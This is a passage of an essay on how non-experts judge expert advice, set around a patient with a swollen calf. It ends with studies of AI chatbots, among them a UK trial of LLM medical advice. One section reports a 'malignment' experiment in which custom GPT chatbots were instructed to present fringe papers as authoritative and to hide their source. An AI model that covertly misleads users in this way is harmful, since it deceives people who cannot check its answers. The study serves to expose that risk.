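The calculation assumes that poor advisers do not adapt, but they have good reason to. If they learn to answer as smoothly as good ones, 80 good and 80 poor advisers show the sign, so it is worthless and her estimate stays at 50%. If the poor ones work harder at it than the good ones and 90% of them show it, her estimate should fall slightly, to 47%. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns against judging experts by their demeanour wherever people will pay well for a convincing manner, as lawyers do when they hire witnesses. The philosopher Neil Levy raises a similar worry about Goldman's list as a whole. Fluency is also worthless as a sign when an AI system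 writes equally fluent prose whether it is right or wrong.

Collecting several signs can make up for the weakness of each. Two independent signs that each appear in 80% of good advisers and 50% of poor ones would raise the woman's confidence that her adviser is good from 50% to about 72%. The second sign adds nothing, however, if it has the same source as the first, as when a smooth manner and a confident tone both come from the same afternoon of coaching.

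### Agreement and independence

The same condition applies to second opinions. Goldman gives two cases in which it would be a mistake for the woman to ask more people and go with the majority, because the number of believers does not make the claim more likely to be true. In one, a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, a listener hears a rumour from four people who all heard it from a fifth.

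He supports this with a result from probability theory. Let H be the claim that she has a clot, and suppose that two advisers, X and Y, both believe it. How far their agreement should move her depends on the product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

The left-hand ratio measures what X's opinion is worth on its own, and the right-hand ratio measures what Y adds. If Y copies everything X says, Y agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the right-hand ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by repeating X's opinion only 80% of the time, provided that the rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

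In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett gives figures for how much difference this makes. Suppose two advisers are each right five times out of six, and the woman begins with even odds. If one tells her that she has a clot, her confidence should rise to 83%. If the other independently agrees, it should rise to 96%, but if the other simply copied the answer, it should stay at 83%. Barnett also considers someone who copies an answer but then checks it and catches half of the mistakes. That person's agreement would raise her confidence to about 91%.

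Advisers' opinions can depend on each other even if the advisers have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chick by the same rule, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. Their unanimous verdict is worth no more than one person's, because anyone who knew the rule could have predicted that they would all agree. AI models that share training data may agree for much the same reason. Barnett's general test is whether the woman could have been certain beforehand that the second adviser would agree with the first. If so, she learns nothing from the agreement. Max would also fail this test, since his opinion is no use to anyone who has already heard from his friend.

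In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He says that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing, and he gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. But he finds some truth in the principle, which he explains through economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, see earlier choices, and start to follow the crowd even when their own information points the other way, so later choices reveal very little.

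Other philosophers have described cases in which an opinion that depends on someone else's seems to count as further evidence. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese overview of the debate by Alves and Posselt, describes two specialists who separately read a new book and accept its main claim. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from only one, because each specialist used their own training to assess it. Barnett discusses a harder case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a student copies a neighbour's exam answer without checking it, but only after deciding that the neighbour is reliable. That decision is a reason to trust the neighbour. Barnett replies that the support comes from the student's favourable judgement, which would count just as much if the student had been ill on the day and never copied anything.

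These cases do less damage to Goldman's argument than they first seem to. He counts a second expert's opinion as additional evidence if that expert has listened to the first one's reasons, looked for flaws and ended up convinced. Coady's point is strongest as a warning against dismissing a majority just because its members have read the same books. Scientists routinely read the same books, and many of them would object if they found an error. Goldman accepts that near-unanimity among experts may settle the matter for a novice, but he rejects counting heads when the two sides are closer in size, because a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one. He says he would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

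The woman needs to know Goldman's ratio, but in practice she has no way to work it out. If she finds six websites that all describe her symptoms as a strain, she usually cannot tell whether six doctors wrote them or five editors copied the sixth.

### Qualifications and interests

Qualifications save her some of this work, because people who know medicine have already tested anyone with a medical degree. Qualifications may be the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to use, since she only has to check that the nurse is registered.

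But she then needs a reason to trust the examiners, as Hardwig saw. A profession can have strict certification, and its members can still know less than they think. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who attacked the mental health professions and questioned the expertise of practitioners with plenty of formal qualifications. Certificates also go out of date. Grundmann points to Peter Duesberg, who made his name as a virologist and later denied that HIV causes AIDS. Anyone who judged Duesberg by reputation alone would have accepted a dangerous falsehood, even though he was speaking about his own field.

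Grundmann considers any appeal to other experts circular. Their agreement is good evidence only if they are experts, and a novice who could already tell that would not need the evidence. He avoids the circle by starting from science as an institution. When science works properly, it admits trained people, rewards criticism and makes its members compete, so a layperson can treat membership as a minimal sign of expertise and then follow the consensus among members. This is probably the best rule available to someone with no training, but it is only as reliable as the institution. It also gives little guidance about one person's sore leg, because no scientific consensus exists on a single case.

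Interests are often easier to discover than competence. If the pharmacist sells a cream for strained muscles, the woman should take that into account. Goldman reports a 1999 analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies might prefer to pay for studies of their most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that their researchers were wrong. But a reader who knows that 95% of company-sponsored studies don't reach unfavourable conclusions learns little from another that doesn't.

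This kind of evidence can fail in several ways. Comparing two advisers doesn't help if both have something to gain. A whole field may exaggerate its results to attract money, and then asking a second member of the field will not expose the bias. Grundmann also notes that the absence of bias is no sign of knowledge. For example, an honest friend with nothing to sell can still tell the woman to rest her leg despite having no medical training.

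### Eclipses and track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. They seem at first to raise Socrates' problem again, because the woman would need to know about clots to find out how often the nurse has been right about them. Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another.

His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Someone living in 2000 without training in astronomy could only guess whether it was true. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe can find out by going outside. If an astronomer has predicted many eclipses and novices have seen each of them happen, they can conclude that the astronomer knows something they don't, without learning how the predictions work.

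Repairs provide a similar test. Someone who cannot say what is wrong with an air conditioner can see whether it runs after the mechanic has left. A correct answer shows very little when there were few possible answers, as in a coin toss, but a doctor who finds the one effective medicine among thousands has probably not guessed. Goldman adds that a few proven experts can lead a novice to many more, since it is reasonable to expect the people they train and recommend to be competent too.

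This is the best reply to Socrates, because it shows how someone who isn't a doctor could recognise one. But it has severe limits in medicine. A strained muscle gets better whatever the adviser says, so a patient who rests it and recovers may credit advice that made no difference. Goldman says that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones, but a patient has no untreated patients to compare themselves with. If the advice is wrong about a clot, the patient may find out too late for the knowledge to help.

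Grundmann adds that many subjects, including history and philosophy, do not make predictions of the required kind, and that scientists often confirm theirs in laboratories, with results that outsiders cannot read. Even where records exist, a novice may not have time to look for them. Goldman's own example is a juror who has to weigh two expert witnesses and cannot leave the courtroom to investigate their pasts.

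Huang's simulation in *Track Records* suggests that good records might not be enough even if everyone could see them. Simulated scientists try to work out how biased a coin is. Each one tosses the coin once a round, and everybody's past predictions are public and correctly scored. In one version they rely only on their own tosses, while in the other they also adjust their beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records. In the second version, the scientists settled too early on the opinions of a few, so their beliefs ended up less accurate and prestige within the group was a poorer guide to who was accurate.

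Huang's model weakens the advice to trust whomever the experts respect. In the model, scientists learn from one another, and early success, which may be partly luck, can attract followers whose agreement then looks like confirmation. A patient who only looks up a surgeon's results does not set off the same process.

### Whether people use these signs

Goldman describes what a sensible novice could do. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that he and many of his successors assume a competent, unbiased novice, when real novices differ a great deal. They compare his list with Hugo Mercier's review of the evidence on how people respond to what others tell them. Mercier finds that people consider a source's past performance, access to the facts and likely effort, as well as what the majority thinks. These overlap considerably with Goldman's signs, so people do use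 many of the signs he lists.

People also ask whether a message fits what they already believe, which causes much of the trouble. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo point out that errors of judgement follow social and cultural patterns, and that whole groups of people come to prefer gurus who oppose science. Mercier argues that people who are too tired or distracted to judge a message properly become more stubborn, not more gullible. If that is correct, a person who evaluates messages poorly can believe too little as well as too much. The woman could accept a false reassurance, but she could equally dismiss a correct warning because she has always had healthy legs.

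On balance, the philosophical debate supports a moderate version of the evaluation view. Socrates was wrong to think that only a doctor can recognise a doctor, because outsiders also have evidence of expertise, and over years and many cases some of it is very good. But little of that evidence is available to one person who has to make a single decision quickly, and the signs that are quickest to check are often the easiest to fake.

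### Opposite effects on users and attackers

So far the person judging the information has been someone who deserves help. An untrained would-be attacker also struggles to evaluate information, which protects everybody else. Weak evaluation therefore increases harm to the user but reduces misuse, so where the risk lies depends on which harm is meant.

Let q be the second factor in the two-factor model, the chance that a non-expert picks the correct answer once it has appeared. Then

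expected harm = U × (1 − q) × h + A × q × m

where U is the number of ordinary users facing such a choice, h is the average harm when one of them picks wrongly, A is the number of would-be attackers, and m is the average harm to others when an attacker picks rightly. The first term shrinks as q rises and the second one grows. Better judgement reduces the total only if U × h is greater than A × m.

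Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million patients a year face a choice like the woman's and that one wrong choice in a thousand is fatal. If q rises from 0.4 to 0.5, 100,000 more of them choose correctly and 100 lives are saved. Suppose also that there are 50 would-be attackers, and that each one who picks the right method has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths. The same rise in q leads five more attackers to the right method and adds 50 expected deaths, fewer than the 100 lives saved, so better judgement is worth having. If each attacker's chance of success were 1 in 1,000, the rise would add 500 expected deaths and do more harm than good.

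Nobody knows the value of m, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge and the other obstacles that remain once an attacker has the right instructions. But the formula explains how two people can read the same result differently. If a trial finds that non-experts cannot tell good answers from bad, a doctor will reasonably see a danger to patients, while someone who works to prevent biological attacks may be relieved that attackers could have the same difficulty.

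However, attackers have more difficulty than patients in getting advice. The woman can openly ask a nurse for a second opinion, but an attacker who asks a microbiologist to compare two methods of spreading anthrax risks a police investigation. Few qualified people offer that kind of advice, and anyone who does may be an informer. Most of Goldman's evidence is therefore harder for an attacker to obtain, so weak evaluation protects against misuse better than the behaviour of patients would suggest.

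In other respects the attacker is better off. The woman has to decide once, within a day or two, whereas an attacker may have months for trial and error, and each obvious failure turns an esoteric question into an exoteric one. An attacker can also recruit someone with the training, who by Socrates' argument can tell a sound method from a broken one. Weak evaluation therefore protects best against people who are alone, untrained and in a hurry. A wrong answer is much less of an obstacle to an organised group with specialists and money.

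How closely the two harms are linked depends on whether judgement is specific to a subject. Socrates thought that judging medical claims requires knowledge of medicine. To the extent that he was right, someone who learns to recognise a blood clot becomes a safer patient but no better at choosing a method for growing bacteria. The signs on Goldman's list are more general. Someone who learns to check whether two sources are independent can apply that skill to advice about a sore leg or to instructions for a weapon.

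## The view that the risk lies in whom people trust

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's signs of expertise only seem like something anyone could learn once and apply to any subject. He accepts that the signs identify good experts and that people already use them, but says that using them well in a real dispute requires the expertise that non-experts lack.

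Goldman hoped the signs would distinguish people who have good reasons for trusting an expert from people who are merely lucky. Levy thinks the signs can't do this. In a long-running dispute, people on both sides can work through the list conscientiously and still trust the experts they started with.

### Levy's objection

Skill in argument is an unreliable sign of expertise. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. He suspects that public disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies. Counting only the correct replies doesn't help because, as Grundmann noted, only an expert can identify them.

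Agreement among experts is more promising. Levy considers consensus strong evidence, and it is easy to find because newspapers report it and anyone can look up how often other scientists cite a paper. But clever dissenters seldom deny that most experts disagree with them. They say the experts copy one another or keep quiet to protect their careers. The listener then has to judge whether the experts are independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence.

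Judging whether experts defer too much to one another is harder than Goldman's example of the guru and his followers suggests, because good scientists also rely heavily on one another, as in Hardwig's example of a paper with 99 authors. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignores whole lines of research because colleagues have given up on them. The right amount of deference differs between fields, and only someone who knows glaciology can tell whether glaciologists defer too much. An outsider who thinks scientists check everything for themselves may mistake ordinary teamwork for a conspiracy.

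Levy finds similar problems with the other signs. If a driver's new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Qualifications don't settle long disputes either, since both sides usually have qualified supporters. For example, people who set out to spread doubt about climate science had an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

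Levy compares a novice who judges between experts to someone engaged in *epistemic trespassing*, in which an expert settles a question in someone else's field. A virologist, for example, is typically not competent to judge whether a lockdown did more good than harm. Philosophers who write about trespassing treat such verdicts as unreliable, even though the trespasser has scientific training. Levy reasons that if the virologist should refrain from judging, so should a novice deciding which of two glaciologists to believe, who lacks even that training.

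The comparison is a little unfair, because the virologist is judging evidence and Goldman's novice is judging people. Levy answers that judging people turns into judging evidence as soon as somebody contests the signs of expertise. That seems right for public disputes in which one side works hard to look expert, but it is less convincing for the woman with the swollen calf, since nobody is campaigning to make muscle strains seem plausible. Levy also allows, in a footnote, that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out, because the chooser can build on whatever the experts agree about. If the pharmacist and the nurse both say that a clot would need treatment the same day, the woman has a good reason to go to hospital without deciding which of them is right about her leg.

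### How trust spreads

According to Levy, people use signs of expertise to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the professors they appoint, and then the claims those professors make. The average viewer of Fox News and the average reader of the *New York Times* both judge an expert's standing from a caption or a line of introduction, and Levy thinks both are responding rationally to the little information they are given. People who reject climate science usually do so because they began by trusting unreliable sources and extended their trust from there, not because they forgot to check credentials.

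If this is correct, teaching people to evaluate sources will achieve little, because the outcome depends on where their trust begins. Levy advises individuals to "trust well", though he admits this advice may not be very useful. He puts more hope in changing people's surroundings. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, governments and traders developed substitutes for personal reputation, such as trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants the equivalent for information, so that reliable news outlets reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He also warns that whoever controlled such arrangements would be tempted to abuse them.

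### Anderson's case for ordinary citizens

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was much more hopeful. Citizens cannot judge most science directly, but Anderson argues that they have a "second-order capacity" to judge who is trustworthy and whether those people agree, and that this takes a high-school education and the ability to search the web.

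Anderson asks citizens to check an expert's competence, honesty and willingness to answer critics. The scale for competence has eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the field in question. Signs of dishonesty include taking money from an interested party and quoting people out of context.

The most original check is whether someone answers their critics. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils of creatures in between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. The denier then repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

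Anderson tried the method on climate change in April 2010. A web search for "global warming" led to Wikipedia, and links from there led to a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause. The links also led to a rival petition with 31,072 signatures. Only about 1,400 of the signatories claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and when *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in climate science, it found one active researcher.

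This shows that the evidence was easy to find, but a professor of philosophy did the searching, so the result is a weak guide to how other people would judge the same pages. The method also starts from trust in Wikipedia, national academies and peer review, as Levy would expect. A reader who thought all three were corrupt would learn nothing from it. Anderson concedes that if the denier had falsely replied that two of the whale fossils were really reptiles, a layperson could not have faulted the form of the reply. The test therefore exposes clumsy deniers but not the skilful ones Levy is worried about.

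Anderson also knew that many Americans were not reaching the right conclusion. The share who believed that human activity had caused global warming fell from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010. Anderson's explanation is that people can pick out reliable experts but are often not disposed to do so, and an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues supports this. They showed participants a photograph of an author with impressive academic credentials. When the author called climate change a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same author called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did.

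The credentials had not changed, so the participants were judging the expert partly by the conclusion. Anderson sees a bias that stops people from using an ability they have. Levy could read the same results as showing that people trust those who make claims they already accept. Both think people's surroundings need to change, and Anderson suggests that evangelical preachers could explain climate science to their own congregations. Anderson expects that citizens in a healthier culture would work out for themselves which experts to trust, while Levy expects them to go on relying on the cues around them, which means that somebody has to keep those cues trustworthy.

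### Bubbles and echo chambers

The access view assumes that people who lack good information will use it once they get it. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, explains that this assumption holds in an *epistemic bubble*, where people don't hear certain voices because their sources leave them out, often by accident. In Nguyen's example, someone who gets the news from friends who are all professors of aesthetics will hear about the new opera but may miss the country's slide into fascism. The assumption fails in an *echo chamber*, where people may hear outside voices but the group has taught them that outsiders are dishonest or malicious.

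The two-factor model from the start of this inquiry shows the difference between a bubble and an echo chamber. Suppose a person in a bubble comes across the correct answer 20% of the time and accepts it in 80% of those cases, so they end up with it 16% of the time. If an AI system raises the first figure to 90%, the result rises to 72%. A person in an echo chamber might come across the correct answer 90% of the time but accept it in only 10% of those cases, which gives 9%. Even if they always came across it, the result would rise only to 10%.

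It could also fall, because many echo chambers prepare their members for disagreement. Suppose that a group's leader says that a vaccine is dangerous and that doctors will lie about it. Goldman's ratio for the worth of an adviser's opinion is then

P(doctors call it safe, if it is safe) / P(doctors call it safe, if it is dangerous)

Most people think doctors would be unlikely to call an unsafe vaccine safe, so they treat the doctors' opinion as strong evidence. A member of the group thinks doctors would call the vaccine safe whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand doctors provide no evidence. The member has treated the doctors' independent judgments as if they were coordinated. Worse, the leader correctly predicted what doctors would say, which members may take as a reason to trust the leader more.

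Nguyen's real example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that a pizza restaurant housed a child sex-trafficking ring. One believer, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the forum where the theory had grown decided he was a paid actor.

This is also a problem for the evaluation view. Nguyen describes a teenager who grew up in an echo chamber and is curious, hard-working and careful to check every new source. The teenager checks each source against beliefs that came from the echo chamber, so each check makes the outside world look less reliable.

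It is unclear how many people are in this position. Several studies have found that people on the left and right see many of the same news sites, and some researchers concluded that the worry was exaggerated. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since a person can read a newspaper every day and believe none of it. That is a fair reply, but it means that answering the question requires studies that measure whom people believe as well as what they read.

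### Fluency without expertise

In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues argue that citizens take fluent language as a sign of expertise because they have few better signs to go on. This was reasonable until recently, since someone who could write a convincing page of physics had usually studied physics. With a language model, people can now produce such a page without having studied the subject. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leading models now routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, so style no longer separates people from machines either.

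Developers adjust models after training to suppress racist and other objectionable material, a process they call alignment. Collins and colleagues point out that the same kind of adjustment could promote misleading material, and call this "malignment". To demonstrate it, they built two custom chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One specialised in gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that physicists first detected in 2015. The other specialised in the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but cannot yet derive from any theory.

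The team altered the chatbots without retraining the model. Two physicists picked ten papers on each subject from viXra, a website for work outside the scientific mainstream, and their colleagues uploaded them. The team instructed the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, to avoid comparing them with mainstream work and to give no references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and the rest would take a few more hours. The physicists then asked the altered chatbots and ordinary ChatGPT 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten.

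Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the altered chatbots mostly scored between 0 and 2. One altered chatbot answered yes when asked whether the fine-structure constant could be derived from the best way of packing spheres, and described models that supposedly did it. The physicists know of no such connection. The other chatbot agreed that detectors had picked up real signals but denied that these were ripples in spacetime.

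The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, so they could hardly have marked blind, although the errors are too gross for this to matter much. A bigger weakness is that the team tested no lay readers. The evidence that non-experts would be fooled comes from the three authors who are not physicists, who say they could not have told the two sets of answers apart without help. The experiment therefore leaves open how far people rely on fluency, but it does establish that someone can, in a few days, replace a chatbot's content while keeping its manner, and that a user would see no sign of the change. It gives no reason to distrust the unaltered system, which did well.

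AI systems can also remove evidence about the source. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how people used to get a list of pages and now often get one answer that a model has put together from several. With a list, the woman could see that one page came from a hospital and another from a company that sells muscle cream, but in the combined answer she may not know which of them she is reading. Some systems cite their sources, but they may cite a page that merely repeats the original, or make a source up. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) includes epistemic bubbles among the risks that language models pose to truth. An answer that leaves out the hospital's page creates a small bubble in Nguyen's sense, because it omits a voice without discrediting it.

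### Whether an AI system can be an authority

A user who can judge neither the content nor the manner of an answer might still do well to defer to the system, if it deserves deference. Philosophers have begun to argue about whether an AI system can be an *epistemic authority*, a source whose word someone should accept because it is much better placed to know. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some can. On the definition Lange adopts, authority is relative to a person. A nurse is an authority for the woman if the nurse is in a much better position to know about legs, can and will help, and the woman correctly recognises this. None of these conditions obviously requires the source to have beliefs, so a reliable machine could qualify.

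*Preemptionism* is the view that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons. The argument for it is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the AI system is right 90% of the time and the woman's hunch 60% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 42 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 36 of those. She will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the system, but only 75% of the time if she follows her hunch in half of their disagreements.

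Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism for AI. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered what they know. The woman might then never mention her flight. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an opaque system's verdict may end up with no reasons at all. That worry applies more to a program that classifies scans than to a chatbot, which will explain its answer on request, though the explanation may also be fluent but wrong.

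Lange's alternative is to defer by default and stop in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user knows something relevant that the system has probably not considered.

This is sensible advice for a radiologist. For the woman, Levy's objection applies again to the first three conditions, because she would need some expertise to know where a system has proved reliable or whether a second authority is comparable. The fourth suits her better, since she knows about her flight and the system does not, but she still has to suspect that the flight matters. Lange also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. Narrow tools for reading medical images come closest, when they have gone through rigorous clinical testing.

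Other philosophers deny that AI systems can have this status. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), a reply to the philosopher Rico Hauswald, Mizrahi argues that language models produce bullshit, which in philosophy means talk produced without regard for whether it is true. Mizrahi adds that they cannot take responsibility or be held to account for what they produce. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that high accuracy does not amount to genuine expertise. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, they still allow AI systems a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

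The woman can ignore the part of this dispute that is about what "expert" and "authority" should mean. A system, like Max with his mathematician friend, can be worth consulting even if it understands nothing. Mizrahi's point about accountability matters more to her. A nurse who gives careless advice can lose the right to practise, so the woman has a reason to trust nurses even if she knows no medicine. A chatbot has nothing to lose, although the company behind it might if the law made the company liable. That kind of accountability would be one of the mechanisms Levy is asking for.

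Better-placed trust increases the danger of misuse, however, because a would-be attacker who defers to a reliable system gets the benefit of its judgement without having any of their own.

### People who already trust the wrong sources

Levy accepts that his advice to trust well is useless to people who trust the wrong sources. They can check credentials, track records and funding as carefully as anyone and still move from one unreliable source to the next. This is an awkward gap in a view about where risk lies, because these people are the most likely to refuse good advice.

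Nguyen does describe a way out, the *social epistemic reboot*, in which a member suspends all their beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and starts again by tentatively trusting every source equally. This would undo the advantage the echo chamber gained by reaching them before other sources did. But Nguyen doubts that most people could do it, and members have little reason to try, since their beliefs already explain everything they come across.

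Derek Black, whose father was a neo-Nazi, became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, left the movement and spent years forming a new view of the world. Nguyen concludes that the way to undo an echo chamber is to repair trust between its members and outsiders, because the members have already learned to dismiss the facts that outsiders offer.

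One story cannot show how often this works. The same approach could also work for an outsider who is wrong, such as a cult recruiter who invites people to dinner. But the dinners did provide evidence against the belief that outsiders mean harm, which echo chambers rely on.

Institutions such as those Levy proposes would require less of individuals, but information is harder to regulate than food. A law requiring clean milk protects even shoppers who despise the government, but patients who despise the government may reject an adviser because a ministry has approved it. Better institutions would therefore be most useful to people in bubbles and people who have not yet decided whom to trust, and least useful to those in echo chambers.

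AI systems could make this group's situation better or worse. Someone who distrusts doctors may be willing to listen to a chatbot because it doesn't belong to a hospital, and if its answers are good, that person could come to trust other sources too. But people in an echo chamber could also set up their own chatbot, as cheaply as the physicists did, and warn other members that all other chatbots lie.

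## What non-experts do with health advice from AI

In a trial of 1,298 UK adults without medical training, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how often participants came across a correct diagnosis, and how often they accepted it once they had. They published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots.)

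Each participant read about a medical problem and had to decide what to do, as if it had come up at home. The ten problems ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. One was a pulmonary embolism, the blocked lung artery that threatens the woman with the swollen calf. The descriptions also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and habits, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

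They then chose which of five levels of care they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had written the problems and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that might explain each problem. The team counted a participant's answer about conditions as correct if it included anything on the four doctors' combined list.

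Three groups had to consult an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. All three models came out in spring 2024, and the team collected its data between August and October of that year, so the results describe models that are now more than two years old.

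### Where the correct condition got lost

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the team gave them the full descriptions directly. When participants described the problem themselves, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average (65.7% with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+). Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers.

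The drop from 95% to 69% is a failure of elicitation, because the models could name the right condition but didn't always do so in conversation with participants. The drop from 69% to 34% is mainly a failure of evaluation, because the right condition was on the screen and participants left it out of their answers. In the two-factor model, the correct answer appeared with a probability of about 0.69, and people picked it at most half the time (0.345 / 0.69 = 0.50). The true figure may be lower, since some participants probably thought of the right condition themselves.

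If a relevant condition had come up in 95% of conversations and people had still picked it only half the time it came up, just under half of them would have identified one. If they had instead picked every relevant condition that actually came up, 69% would have. Poor evaluation therefore lowered the success rate more than poor elicitation did.

The control group, which had a search engine, named a relevant condition more often than any of the AI groups. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, or roughly 47% of answers if the AI groups did so in about a third of theirs. Perfect elicitation alone would therefore have brought the AI groups about level with the control group.

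It isn't clear why talking to an AI model should make people worse at this. Search engines may not explain much of the control group's success. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an earlier study in which only a small fraction of people changed their diagnosis after searching the web. The control group may have done well because many of them already recognised the conditions, most of which are common. Someone who asked a chatbot might have abandoned a correct first guess.

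### What people leave out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only some of the relevant facts, and in 7 of those they mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones problem never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people with bleeding around the brain described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

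People without medical training often don't know which facts matter, such as whether a headache came on suddenly. Doctors ask about these facts, but earlier chatbots often answered straight away. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, physicians marked between 22% and 43% of the answers as problematic, depending on the chatbot. One of the faults they looked for was failing to ask a necessary question. For example, if a parent wrote that a child had passed out while playing sport, a good answer would ask about possible heart trouble.

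The models also made mistakes that had little to do with what people told them. One expanded on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a participant's message, which were incidental to the problem. Another recommended that someone in Britain call part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

A model's performance alone poorly predicted its performance with people. Llama 3 did best alone, naming a relevant condition 99.2% of the time, but it did so almost a third less often in conversation. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation. The team also replaced the participants with an AI model that played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on the ten problems were unrelated to real people's scores.

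Researchers tested how urgently ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, told people to seek care. An OpenAI spokesperson responded in 2026 that the test did not reflect typical use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026). That is a reasonable objection to any test without real users. But participants in the British trial could also send as many messages as they liked, and in 9 of the 30 conversations they started with an incomplete description and never added to it.

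### Choosing from the suggestions

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct. If they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their picks would have been correct, so their own judgement raised that share by less than five percentage points.

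This is the trial's most direct evidence for the evaluation view, but participants could leave out a correct condition for other reasons. They earned £2.25 each, and some may have considered a condition without bothering to write it down. The scoring also didn't penalise wrong guesses, which favours long lists. If the models, when questioned directly, gave longer lists than participants did, part of the gap between 95% and 34% comes from the scoring.

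The conversations show how a few participants chose. One followed the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident", a kind of sign Goldman considered weak. Another held back some of the symptoms and later used them to check whether the model's suggestions fitted. This clever test turned part of an esoteric question into something a layperson could check. A third noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it to the right conclusion. Participants were also more confident, on average, when they had chosen the right level of care, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong.

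The question about the level of care matters more to the woman, because she needs to reach a hospital but doesn't need to know the name of her condition. Participants chose the right level about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and the AI groups did no better or worse than the control group. All the groups tended to choose too little care.

The models' errors were a large part of the problem on this question. On their own, the models chose the right level in only 56.3% of cases, so someone who always followed them would have been wrong more than four times in ten. Better judgement of the models' advice could therefore have improved people's decisions only to a limited extent.

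### Judging one answer at a time

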